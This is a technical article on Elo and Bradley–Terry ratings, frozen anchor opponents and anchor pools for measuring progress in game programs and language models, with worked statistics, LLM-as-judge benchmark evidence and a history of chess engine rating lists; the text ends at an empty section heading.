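# Frozen reference opponents and anchor pools for calibrating ratings during optimisation

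## Ratings, rating pools and what a frozen opponent adds

An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from the results of games against other rated players. Arpad Elo, a physicist at Marquette University, developed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, and Elo described it in full in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). People who build game-playing programs and language models now use Elo or similar ratings to judge whether a new version is better than the old one.

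That last use has a weakness, because whoever is improving a program often also controls the *rating pool*, the set of players whose games against one another determine the ratings. When the training process supplies the opponents and sets the pairings, a *candidate* (the program, network or model version being optimised) can gain rating points without playing any better. The usual remedy is to make the candidate play a *frozen opponent*, whose program, weights and settings no longer change. A frozen opponent is an *anchor* if its rating also stays constant, so that other ratings can be measured from it. Several anchors of different strengths make an *anchor pool*.

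### The Elo formula and the update rule

If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A in a game between them is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points give 76% and 400 points give 91%. Elo's original version used a normal curve, and most current versions use the logistic curve above; the two differ little. FIDE (2023), in its rating regulations, still works from a printed table, which has 92% at 400 points.

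After the game, the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. A larger K makes ratings respond more quickly to real changes in strength, but also more strongly to luck. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most other players and 10 for players who have ever reached 2400. When both players have the same K, the winner gains what the loser loses, so the sum of all ratings in the pool stays constant, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan note in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024). New points enter the pool only when new players join.

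### Fitting all the games at once

Updating after each game suits a federation that publishes a list every month. The drawback is that the ratings depend on the order of the games. A whole-history fit avoids this by taking all the results together and finding the ratings under which those results were most likely. The model behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets

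$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Setting $\gamma = 10^{R/400}$ gives the Elo formula again. The fit maximises the sum, over all games, of the logarithm of the winner's probability. Elo's rule works towards the same maximum one game at a time. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes the rule as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, which is K.

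The difference matters most when the games are unevenly spread. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives the example of two newcomers, A and B, who play many games against each other and none against anybody else. Suppose both end up rated 1500, and A then plays established players and climbs to 1700. B's rating should rise too, because the earlier games showed that B is about as good as A. Game-by-game updating leaves B at 1500, whereas a whole-history fit raises B's rating along with A's.

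The Bradley–Terry model assumes that players' strengths do not change during the games in the record. This holds for a program with fixed weights, though not for people, and *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how far human and language-model judges agree, fits its model ratings this way for that reason. A candidate changes during optimisation, but a developer can enter each saved version as a separate player with fixed strength. The assumption seems to do little harm even where it is false. On 2.3 million games between people on the KGS Go server, Coulom's static fit predicted the winner 55.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for plain Elo.

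Coulom describes BayesElo, the program that made the static fit, in *Bayesian Elo Rating*. It uses an iterative method from Hunter's *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (2004) and adds a prior, an assumption made before any games, that ratings probably lie close together. Some such assumption is necessary because a player who has won every game otherwise has no finite best-fitting rating. Any finite lead corresponds to an expected score below 100%. BayesElo rates a player who has won one game out of one 82 points above the loser, and a player who has won ten out of ten 338 points above. The prior also makes ratings from a few games come out too close together.

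*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel), developed to match players on Microsoft's Xbox Live service, represents a player's skill as a bell curve instead of a single number. The mean is the estimated skill, and the width shows how uncertain the estimate is. Each result shifts the mean and usually narrows the curve. Leaderboards often show a cautious figure, the mean minus three standard deviations.

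### The number that games cannot supply

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player in the pool leaves every prediction and every later rating change the same. Similarly, multiplying all the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model by the same factor leaves its predictions unchanged. Games within the pool therefore cannot determine the overall level of the ratings, however many are played, and somebody has to fix one number by convention.

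Elo pointed out that the chess rating scale has no fixed reference points, unlike thermometers, which have the ice point and the steam point, or weights, which had a standard kilogram in a vault at Sèvres. One practical consequence, described in the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 3*, is that if everyone in one part of the world is 200 points underrated, ratings there will still work soundly as long as nobody plays outside it.

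A common convention is to hold the pool's average rating constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the usual normalisation for a Bradley–Terry fit. It is a poor choice for a developer because the average depends on who is in the pool. Suppose ten equally strong players are all rated 1500, and ten players who are 400 points weaker join them. Keeping the average at 1500 moves the original ten to 1700 and places the new ones at 1300. The rating differences are all correct, but the original ten have gained 200 points without playing any better.

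A related problem affects any *self-play rating*, which is computed only from games between versions of the same program. Two training runs that never play each other produce separate scales, so a rating of 2000 in one has no known relation to a rating of 2000 in the other. Hamilton and colleagues state this formally as a condition that ratings have a unique solution only if a chain of games connects every player to every other. A frozen opponent that plays in both runs connects them.

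*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an especially clear example of the convention. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play at Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and ran about 700 million matches between saved versions. Those matches gave only relative ratings, so he had the best versions play MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and fixed MoHex's rating at zero. A rating of −50 therefore means "almost perfect" on every board size he used. Few games have such an opponent. Nobody has a perfect player for chess or full-size Go, for example.

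### How a candidate gains points without getting stronger

*Rating inflation* is a rise in rating numbers without a matching rise in strength. It needs no cheating and no mistake in the formula.

Suppose a candidate has a true strength of 1500 that never changes, and a rating of 1500 to match. The pool keeps admitting new players, and each one starts on the default rating, which is often 1500 as in the version of Elo that *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) reviews. The new players really play at 1100. Against each of them the formula predicts a score of 50%, and the candidate scores about 91%. With K = 16 it gains on average

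$$16 \times (0.909 - 0.5) \approx 6.5 \text{ points a game.}$$

After about nineteen such games, the candidate is rated 1600. Its gains shrink as its rating rises, because the formula predicts a higher score, but they stop only at 1900, where the predicted score reaches the 91% the candidate has been scoring. Each newcomer entered the pool rated 400 points above its actual strength, and the candidate gained some of those extra points.

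Partly for this reason, FIDE has no default rating. A newcomer to its list needs at least five games against rated opponents, and FIDE calculates the first rating from those results plus two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Players can still gain points from weak opponents in other ways. Until 2025 FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so a top player who beat a far weaker one always gained 0.8 of a point. Chess.com's *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points from eleven wins over players rated as low as 1800. FIDE then removed the rule for players rated 2650 and above.

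Now let the inflated candidate, at 1600, meet an anchor whose number stays at 1500 and whose true strength is also 1500. The formula predicts 64% and the candidate scores 50%, so it loses on average

$$16 \times (0.640 - 0.5) \approx 2.2 \text{ points a game.}$$

The rating loses half of its excess in about thirty games, drifts back to 1500 and stays near it. Its precision depends partly on the anchor's strength relative to the candidate's.

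An anchor corrects a rating only to the extent that the rating depends on games against it. If the candidate plays half its games against the anchor and half against newcomers with the default rating of 1500, its rating settles at about 1650, still 150 points too high. To prevent this, either the candidate's official rating has to come from anchor games alone, or the newcomers have to be rated against the anchor first. A newcomer of strength 1100 would score 9% against the anchor and receive a rating near 1100, so beating it would raise the candidate's rating very little.

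### Fixed program, fixed number, kept out of training

People often call an opponent "fixed" without saying what about it is fixed. The word can refer to three properties, and an opponent can have any one of them without the others.

**A fixed program** keeps the reference from drifting. Everything that affects play must stay the same, so a chess engine that moves to a faster computer under the same time limit is no longer fixed. Suppose an upgrade makes an opponent 100 points stronger but its rating stays at 1500. An unchanged candidate, also rated 1500, now scores 36% against it and drops to 1400. If the opponent gets weaker instead, the candidate's rating rises, and a developer would mistake that for progress.

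Fixing the reference opponent's rating prevents inflation from passing into it. In the earlier example, the candidate is rated 1600 and the opponent 1500, although their true strength is equal. If the opponent's program never changes but its rating moves after each game, the candidate loses 2.2 points in the first game on average and the opponent gains 2.2. Their ratings meet at 1550, so half of the inflation remains and will pass to the next candidate that plays that opponent. A whole-history fit can prevent this by shifting all the ratings equally after each fit to return the anchor to its fixed rating. One anchor is enough for this. Fixing a second anchor's rating also fixes the difference between the two, which may not match their true relative strength.

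**Keeping the opponent out of training** prevents *overfitting to an anchor*, in which a candidate learns to beat one particular opponent without becoming stronger against others. For example, a candidate might exploit a weakness in the opening play of an anchor rated 1500 and score 76% against it, while still scoring 50% against every other player of strength 1500. Its anchored rating is then 1700, which is 200 points too high even though the anchor's program and rating have stayed fixed. A fixed program may even make overfitting worse, because the candidate can keep exploiting any weakness it finds.

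Choosing between candidates by their results against an anchor can also inflate the winner's rating, even if no candidate trained against that anchor. Suppose twenty candidates of exactly the anchor's strength each play 100 games against it with no draws. The highest score among them will be about 59% on average, which corresponds to an apparent improvement of 65 points, and a developer who keeps that candidate has selected it by chance. New games would show that the result was luck. But if a candidate wins because it happens to suit this anchor, new games against the same anchor would repeat the error. A *held-out opponent*, in the strict sense, is therefore a frozen opponent that the candidate never trains against and that plays no part in choosing between candidates.

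### When one number per player is not enough

A single rating often fails to predict a player's results against everyone, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Results are *non-transitive* when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, yet C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A candidate's rating can depend on how often it meets each anchor, even if the candidate itself doesn't change. For example, two anchors, P and Q, might both be rated 1500, while the candidate scores 70% against P and 30% against Q, perhaps because it attacks well and P defends badly. A score of 70% corresponds to a lead of about 147 points, so games against P imply a rating of 1647, and games against Q imply 1353. Equal numbers of games against each give 1500. If four games in five are against P, the overall score is 62% and the rating is near 1585. The optimiser therefore must not choose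 which anchor the candidate meets. A training process that is rewarded for the rating and can pick the opponents can gain almost 300 points by always picking P instead of Q.

Hamilton and colleagues prove that if the true advantages between players do not fit a single rating per player exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the players, and a three-player cycle shows how it works. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 70% of the time. If only A–B and B–C games take place, A ends up 147 points above B and 294 above C, though C would beat A in most of their games. If only B–C and C–A games take place, B is on top and A is last. They also prove that any one schedule leads to a single set of final ratings if it is held constant and connects all the players. When the pairings depend on the current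 ratings, that guarantee no longer holds, and the ratings may never settle.

Duplicates in the pool have a similar effect to a skewed schedule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that clones, meaning players that perform alike, can distort Elo ratings. In the example above, a pool with three copies of P and one of Q, each met equally often, would rate the candidate at about 1570. Self-play training routinely fills pools with near-copies. Herbrich and colleagues saw a related problem with people, some of whom protected or boosted their Xbox Live ratings by picking opponents carefully.

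Elo can mispredict results even without a cycle. The formula requires rating differences to add up, so if A scores 76% against B and B scores 76% against C, it predicts that A will score 91% against C. In a real game the figure might be 80%, so the prediction would be wrong even though the three players have a consistent order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, prove that Elo can fail on simple games with such an order.

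How much this matters depends on the game. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a finding that the Bradley–Terry model poorly fits matches among about 200 chess programs, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites earlier work that found non-transitivity among Go programs and in human chess. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes many real games as shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles at middling skill and few among the best players. If this is right, a candidate is most exposed to cycles partway through its development, when the developer is also making most of the decisions about what to keep.

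Fixing the anchor pool's schedule in advance, and using it for every candidate, stops the optimiser from exploiting the mixture. It does not make the mixture correct, because the split of games between P and Q is still somebody's choice. Listing the scores against each anchor separately lets a reader distinguish a player that scores 70% against one and 30% against the other from a player that scores 50% against both, which the single rating does not.

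## How strong the anchors should be

An anchor close to the candidate's strength gives the most precise rating for a given number of games. The rating becomes less precise as the difference in strength grows.

### The standard error of a rating difference

Suppose a candidate plays n games against an anchor, with no draws, and wins a fraction p of them. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

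$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Luck gives the win rate a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in p changes D by 173.7/(p(1−p)) times as much, where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the rating difference:

$$SE(D) = \frac{173.7}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

The table below shows the results for 400 games. The last column gives the number of games needed to bring the error back to 17 points.

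| Candidate's win rate | Rating lead | Standard error, 400 games | Games needed for an error of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 17 | 400 |
| 85% | 301 | 24 | about 780 |
| 95% | 512 | 40 | about 2,100 |
| 99% | 798 | 87 | about 10,100 |

Draws make results less variable. If half the games between two equal players are draws, the rating error after 400 games is about 12 points, compared with about 17 if none are.

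The distant anchor does so badly because improvement barely changes a candidate's score against it. A candidate that starts level with its anchor and gains 50 points wins about 29 more games out of 400, which is easy to detect. If it starts 800 points ahead, the same gain means it loses three of the 400 games instead of four.

*Saturation* occurs when the candidate wins (or loses) nearly every game against an anchor, so the results carry little information. If the candidate wins all 400 games, that is good evidence of a lead of at least 850 points, because a smaller lead would produce that result less than one time in twenty, but it puts no upper limit on the lead. When the candidate loses only a few games, each loss changes the estimate a lot. Four losses in 400 imply a lead of 798 points, two imply 920 and one implies 1,040.

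The rating's standard error is at most 1.4 times its minimum when the candidate's win rate is between 15% and 85%. OpenAI used this window to match versions of OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, with reference opponents. The window includes anchors stronger than the candidate, since a 15% score is as informative as an 85% score.

### A ladder of anchors

A candidate that keeps improving eventually becomes too strong to be rated precisely against any single anchor. If the two start out equal and the candidate then gains 1,200 points, a 400-game match between them has a standard error of about 275 points, which is too large to detect most later changes. With five anchors spaced 300 points apart over the same range, the candidate is never more than 150 points from the nearest one, and a 400-game match against that anchor has a standard error of at most 19 points.

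Every anchor on such a ladder stays frozen, and only which ones a candidate plays changes. The developer should write down the rule for choosing them beforehand, like the rest of the schedule. For example, a candidate could move up a rung once it scores 85% over 400 games. Two candidates being compared should play the same rungs.

Anchors for the top of the rating range are harder to find. If no stronger outside program exists, the developer has to freeze a saved version of the candidate, rate it against the weaker anchors, and add it to the pool as the new strongest anchor.

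### Linking distant strengths

The anchors need ratings of their own, which the developer gets by playing them against one another. If two programs are 1,200 points apart and the developer uses a budget of 1,200 games on a direct match between them, the weaker program can expect to win 1.2 games. The standard error of the estimated rating gap is about 159 points, and even that is optimistic, because there is a 30% chance that the weaker program wins nothing and the match gives no finite estimate.

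With two intermediate programs between them, at 400 and 800 points, and 400 games in each of the three matches, each step has an error of about 30 points. The squares of independent errors add, so the whole chain has an error of 30 × √3, or about 52 points, for the same total number of games.

The best spacing follows from the same formula. Let G be the whole gap, d the size of each step and N the total number of games. There are G/d steps, and each gets an equal share of the games, which gives

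$$SE = \frac{G}{d}\cdot\frac{173.7}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where p is the stronger player's win rate over one step. For a fixed gap and budget, the error is smallest when d²p(1−p) is largest. Wider steps mean fewer errors to add up, but they also make each match more lopsided. Setting the derivative to zero gives d(2p − 1) = 347.4, and the solution is a step of about 417 points, a win rate of 92%.

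The optimum is quite flat, as the figures for the 1,200-point gap show:

| Steps | Size of each step | Win rate per step | Standard error of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 99.9% | 159 |
| 2 | 600 | 96.9% | 58 |
| 3 | 400 | 90.9% | 52 |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 56 |
| 6 | 200 | 76.0% | 70 |
| 12 | 100 | 64.0% | 125 |

The best win rate is 50% for measuring one candidate against one anchor, but 92% for linking two fixed programs across a wide gap.

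All of this assumes that the Elo formula is exactly right, and a wrong formula distorts ratings most in lopsided matches. Suppose that the stronger player in every match forfeits 1% of its games because it crashes. In the direct match, its score drops from 99.9% to 98.9%, and the estimated gap falls by about a third, from 1,200 points to 782. In the three-step chain, each gap of 400 comes out as 382, for a total of 1,145.

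The shape of the curve matters in the same way. A score of 76% means a lead of 200 points on both the logistic curve and the normal curve of Elo's original system, but a score of 99% means 798 points on the logistic curve and 658 on the normal curve. Even two programs that fit the same results may stretch the scale differently. In the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo* (2021), a user who prefers BayesElo reports a common complaint that it makes rating differences too small, and replies that one could equally blame Ordo for making them too large.

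Steps of 300 points are a sensible compromise, because they give about 7% less precision than steps of 400 but keep the stronger player's expected score near 85%. Chains of anchors assume that rating differences add up. If every 400-point step comes out 20 points too wide for some common reason, a chain of three steps is 60 points too wide, and more games will not correct it. A few matches between anchors two steps apart give a check on this. Without intermediate anchors, the scale depends entirely on the part of the rating formula where one side wins nearly every game, as it would for a strong program on the Computer Go Server that played only the much weaker GNU Go.

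### Errors in the anchors' own ratings

A candidate's rating is the anchor's rating plus the measured difference between them, so any error in the anchor's rating carries over in full to the candidate's. If an anchor's rating comes from 400 even games against an older anchor, it has a standard error of 17 points. A candidate that plays 400 even games against the new anchor then has a standard error of about 25 points on the older anchor's scale. Playing 10,000 games instead reduces this only to 18, because the extra games don't reduce the error in the anchor's rating.

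All candidates rated from that anchor share its error. Two of them may both be rated 17 points too high, but the difference between them will still be correct. An anchor's error therefore often does no harm while the same anchor stays in use, but it matters when a candidate moves to another anchor. Suppose anchor P is rated 30 points too high and anchor Q is rated correctly. A candidate that moves from P to Q will lose 30 points, and one that moves from Q to P will gain 30, though neither has changed in strength. If the developer has a candidate play equal numbers of games against both anchors for a while, the ratings from the two sets of games will differ by 30 points and reveal the error.

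Rating software lets the user decide how firmly to fix the anchors' ratings. Ballicora's *Ordo* (2015), a free program that fits all the results at once, sets the pool's average rating to 2300 by default. One option changes this average, and another fixes a named player at a chosen rating and measures everyone else relative to that player. The option list in drj4759 and michiguel's *Ordo 1.0.9 (new features for testers)* also includes a file of several anchors with exact ratings and a file of loose anchors, each with a rating and an uncertainty. With several exact anchors, the fit has to adjust the other ratings while keeping the differences between the anchors fixed, even where the game results contradict those differences.

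Ballicora, posting on the TalkChess forum as michiguel, explains loose anchors in *Ordo's experimental approach*. The rating the user gives an anchor becomes the centre of a bell curve, the uncertainty becomes its width, and the fit balances that curve against the games. An uncertainty of zero fixes the anchor's rating, while an uncertainty of 1,000 leaves it almost free. For example, if an anchor enters at 1500 with an uncertainty of 40, and the games alone would put it at 1560 with a standard error of 30, the combined estimate is about 1538.

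His example is a tournament of chess engines running on 16 processor cores. He took starting ratings from an existing list and estimated each rating's uncertainty from its likely causes. For Houdini 3, he allowed 15 points for error in the list, 30 for the change from one core to sixteen and 20 for the longer games, and took the square root of the sum of their squares to get 39. The Baron's last public release was five years old, so he added 50 points for each year and arrived at 253. After The Baron scored 50% in seven games, its rating rose from 2559 to 2809. Hamsters 0.71 started at 2552 with an uncertainty of 37. It also scored 50% in seven games, but its rating moved by only 21 points, though the two engines may have faced different opponents.

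Other forum members objected. Daniel Shawul argued that engines with strong reputations would keep an advantage even after playing badly, and wanted the same weak starting assumption for every engine. A user called Milos pointed out that the calculation requires the sources of error to be independent, and they are not. michiguel replied that the uncertainties only have to be reasonable, because they damp the rating swings of the first few games and then matter less as more games are played.

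That reply is fair for a tournament, but Milos's objection is a serious one for an anchor pool. Five anchors might each get their rating from 400 even games against the same older program, whose own rating is uncertain by 17 points. Software that treats the five errors as independent would put the error of their average at about 11 points. The correct figure is 19, because all five share the older program's error and averaging cannot reduce it.

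Ordo also lets users enter assumed rating differences between versions of one engine. In that tournament, michiguel entered most new versions as equal to their predecessors, with an uncertainty of 20 points within a season. This option is a poor fit for a developer who is testing for improvement, because it shrinks measured gains. If a new version measured 60 points better, with a standard error of 17, the assumption would reduce the estimated gain to about 34 points.

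Ordo's printed error bars also need care. They can be relative to the anchor or to the pool's average. Neither gives the error of the difference between two candidates, but Ordo can save that in a separate table. Pfannschmidt, in *Does Ordo incorporate priors correctly*, found another problem using a file of just two games. He told Ordo that the advantage of playing White was 50 points, give or take 1, and Ordo reported it back with an error of 0.01, a precision that two games could not justify. Ordo estimates errors by simulating the games many times and refitting, and every refit uses the same firm assumption, which holds the answer in place. Pfannschmidt concluded that this was misleading, though not strictly a bug. He tested the White advantage and the draw rate, but loose anchors with a small uncertainty may have the same problem.

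### The best of many noisy ratings

Even with well-chosen anchors whose ratings are perfect, the highest-rated of several equal candidates will look stronger than it is, by an amount that depends on the standard error. If 100 equal candidates each play 400 games against an equally strong anchor, each rating has a standard error of 17.4 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks about 44 points too strong.

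The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 27 points for ten to 56 for a thousand. It shrinks as each candidate plays more games, and 1,600 games each would halve it. It is larger when the anchors are far from the candidates in strength. At a 95% win rate, where the standard error is 40 points, the best of 100 candidates would look about 100 points too strong.

Real candidates differ a little in strength. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will look about 50 points better than the average candidate but will really be about 12 points better, so about three quarters of the apparent gain is luck.

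The developer can remove this error by discarding the results that picked the winner and rating it again on 400 new games. The new rating is right on average, with the usual error of 17 points, as long as the new games aren't used for another selection. Retesting the ten best candidates and keeping the highest brings back a bias of up to 27 points. The worst case is a search that runs in generations and uses each winner's rating as the baseline for the next. Over ten generations of 100 equal candidates, the rating could rise by 440 points without any improvement.

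This error can also occur on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed language models. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, replies to a critique of its testing of unreleased models. LMArena reports that it tested nine such models for the company Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, and that it publishes results only for models open to the public. If nine models were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest pre-release rating would be about 15 points too high. Whether the published rating keeps that excess depends on whether it is based on new votes.

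### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models often use a single fixed opponent, or anchor, and a recent experiment measured how much the anchor's strength matters. In these benchmarks, a judge, itself a language model, compares each of the tested model's answers with the anchor's answer to the same prompt. Comparing 22 models with one anchor takes far fewer judgements than comparing every pair.

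Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models both from comparisons between every pair and from comparisons with a single anchor. They used the models' answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, of which 500 are difficult questions from real users and 250 are creative writing tasks. Five judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, making more than 850,000 comparisons in total. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to get a full ranking for each judge. They then treated one model as the anchor, ranked the models using only the comparisons with it, and repeated this for all 22.

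Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B Instruct, a middling model, with a tau of .957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of .818. Of the 231 model pairs, about 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma as the anchor and about 21 with o3.

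OpenAI's o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges. The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of DeepSeek-v3's ranking, was the second-worst anchor with that judge but did better than average with two others, perhaps because those judges ranked it differently. In a smaller repeat with 11 models on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the weak Falcon 40B Instruct was clearly the worst anchor, at .600, while two middling models reached .964.

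The researchers also compared the results with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, and agreement was much lower throughout. They report that the choice of anchor changed agreement by .18 to .31, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst of the five judges was about .18. People who run these benchmarks put a lot of effort into choosing the judge but usually take the anchor as given.

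The cause is saturation. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help rank the rest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of comparisons were informative, while o3 Mini had the highest figure, 61%. If a fraction p of the models beat the anchor on some prompt, and there are no ties, two models picked at random get different verdicts with a probability of about 2p(1−p). This probability peaks at 50% when p is one half, and the same p(1−p) term controls the standard error of a rating. The best anchors exceeded 50% only because the judge also distinguished clear wins from slight ones and allowed ties.

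Uninformative prompts increase the number of prompts needed to tell two models apart. The table below gives the number required for a one-sided sign test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. This test counts only the prompts on which the two models differ.

| Better model's win rate where verdicts differ | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best anchor (61% informative) | Total with o3 (45% informative) |
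|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

For a 55% win rate, even the best anchor needs more than the benchmark's 750 prompts. A test that also uses the margin of each verdict reduced the number needed with an average anchor from 1,143 to 930, which is still too many.

When Don-Yehiya and colleagues added anchors one at a time in random order, over 40 shuffles, agreement with the full ranking rose and its spread shrank. Agreement averaged .92 with a single random anchor and was .82 with the strongest model as the only anchor. Adding more anchors to a random first one raised agreement by less than that .10 difference. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of large pools, because each added anchor also brought more judgements and a pool of all 22 reproduces the full ranking by construction.

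They recommend using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models, then testing possible anchors on a small sample. Estimates of informativeness from ten prompts correlated at .87 or better with the values from the full benchmark. They also advise against using an outside anchor unless one is needed. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more work than comparing each model with an anchor. When a developer only wants to know whether a new method beats an existing one, the existing one is the natural opponent.

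The experiment used a judge to rank many fixed models at one moment, whereas a developer follows one candidate as it improves and has no pool of rivals in which to find the middle. Also, none of the models in the experiment was optimised against the anchor. The result still applies in one respect, because the developer needs to tell the candidate's successive versions apart. An anchor in the middle of the versions being compared will separate them best, and that middle moves as training goes on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues likewise conclude that a leaderboard's anchor has to get stronger if the models being compared do.

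### Replacing a baseline

The two best-known benchmarks of this kind have already changed their anchors, which they call baselines. *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) first compared models with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. GPT-4 won 95.3% of those comparisons, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. In January 2024 the benchmark switched its baseline to GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder and the measure closer to the state of the art, according to its documentation.

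The old leaderboard also shows that saturation can make a result look more precise than it is. It gives GPT-4's win rate a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for Guanaco 65B, which won 71.8%. On the Elo scale, GPT-4 has the larger error, about 27 points compared with 14 for Guanaco.

Arena-Hard followed a similar course. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced it, already listed frequent updates as a feature. The first version compared models with a GPT-4 release from March 2023, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, where OpenAI's o1-mini ranks first with an average score of 0.79 out of 1. Version 2.0 uses o3-mini as its baseline, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* gives it exactly 50, the score any baseline must have against itself. o3-mini suited the models of its time, since it was also the most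 informative of the 22 anchors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried. AlpacaEval's replacement baseline looks like a worse choice. When they repeated the test on that benchmark, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the baseline itself, was the second-worst of eleven anchors.

Replacing a baseline is a form of *re-anchoring*, so old scores do not carry over to the new scale. The developer can link the two scales by comparing the old baseline with the new one. Suppose a model beats the old baseline 80% of the time, a lead of 241 points, and the old baseline wins 30% of the time against the new one, a deficit of 147. The model should then be 94 points ahead of the new baseline and win about 63% of comparisons. *AlpacaEval* has a more elaborate method, in which the statistical model that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers can also predict a model's win rate against a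 different baseline.

Both methods assume that one number per model is enough, but judges' preferences do not always fit that assumption. Earlier work cited by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found cycles in the preferences of language-model judges, and rankings that changed with the anchor. A safer way to link two baselines is to run a good sample of models against both and compare the results with the prediction. AlpacaEval still offers its old baseline as a setting, but it changed the judge together with the baseline, so this comparison has to use the same judge for both.

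## Anchors in chess engine rating lists and engine testing

Chess programmers have been choosing, correcting and replacing reference opponents since the 1980s. Volunteers run public lists that rate thousands of chess engines (programs that choose moves) from games the engines play against one another. Nearly all the players on these lists are frozen, because a released version's code doesn't change and its successor is listed as a new player. Yet on several lists, engines' ratings have fallen by 100 points or more even though their code had not changed.

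### Matching a list to human ratings

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) ran one of the earliest engine rating lists. Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* dates it to 1984 and gives its slow time control as 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour. People at the time wanted to know how a machine would do against a master or grandmaster, so SSDF compared its ratings with results against human players and shifted the whole list when they differed.

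In De Billoëz's *Real engine ELO* (2026), a thread on the TalkChess forum, the engine tester John Kominek, who calls the list defunct, quotes the corrections:

| Year | Change to every rating on the list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then a further −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

The corrections add up to a little over 280 points. All were meant to match human ratings, and in 2000 the complaint was that the engines at the top of the list were rated too high compared with people. Each correction changed every engine's rating by the same amount, so the ranking stayed the same, but old printed ratings are useless for judging progress unless the reader adds the corrections back.

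Kominek says SSDF never had as much data linking computers with people as it wanted. Shifting a list also moves every rating by the same amount, so it leaves the gaps between ratings unchanged, and he notes that human ratings are compressed compared with engine ratings. If two engines 500 points apart on a computer list would be only 400 apart in human tournaments, then a list that matches human ratings at 2000 is 100 points too high at 2500. Each new generation of stronger engines would make the top of the list look inflated again. This may partly explain why SSDF needed so many corrections, all of them downwards.

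CCRL ratings, by contrast, may be too low on the FIDE scale. In *CCRL scaling versus human player*, Larry Kaufman, who co-wrote the engine Komodo, argues that an engine rated 2700 by CCRL would have a FIDE rating above 2800. One of his examples is Deep Fritz 10, which CCRL rated 2830. It beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 even though Kramnik had a copy to practise against for months.

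SSDF handled hardware changes more cleanly. When it bought faster test computers, it kept old and new machines on one scale by playing games between them. It also rated each combination of program and machine as a separate player. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), which covers 162,991 games by 435 such combinations, rates Arasan 23.4 at 3524 on SSDF's newer machine and 3439 on its older one. The 85-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much faster hardware helped that engine, because it comes from just 160 games on the newer machine and 361 on the older.

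### Fitting the whole pool

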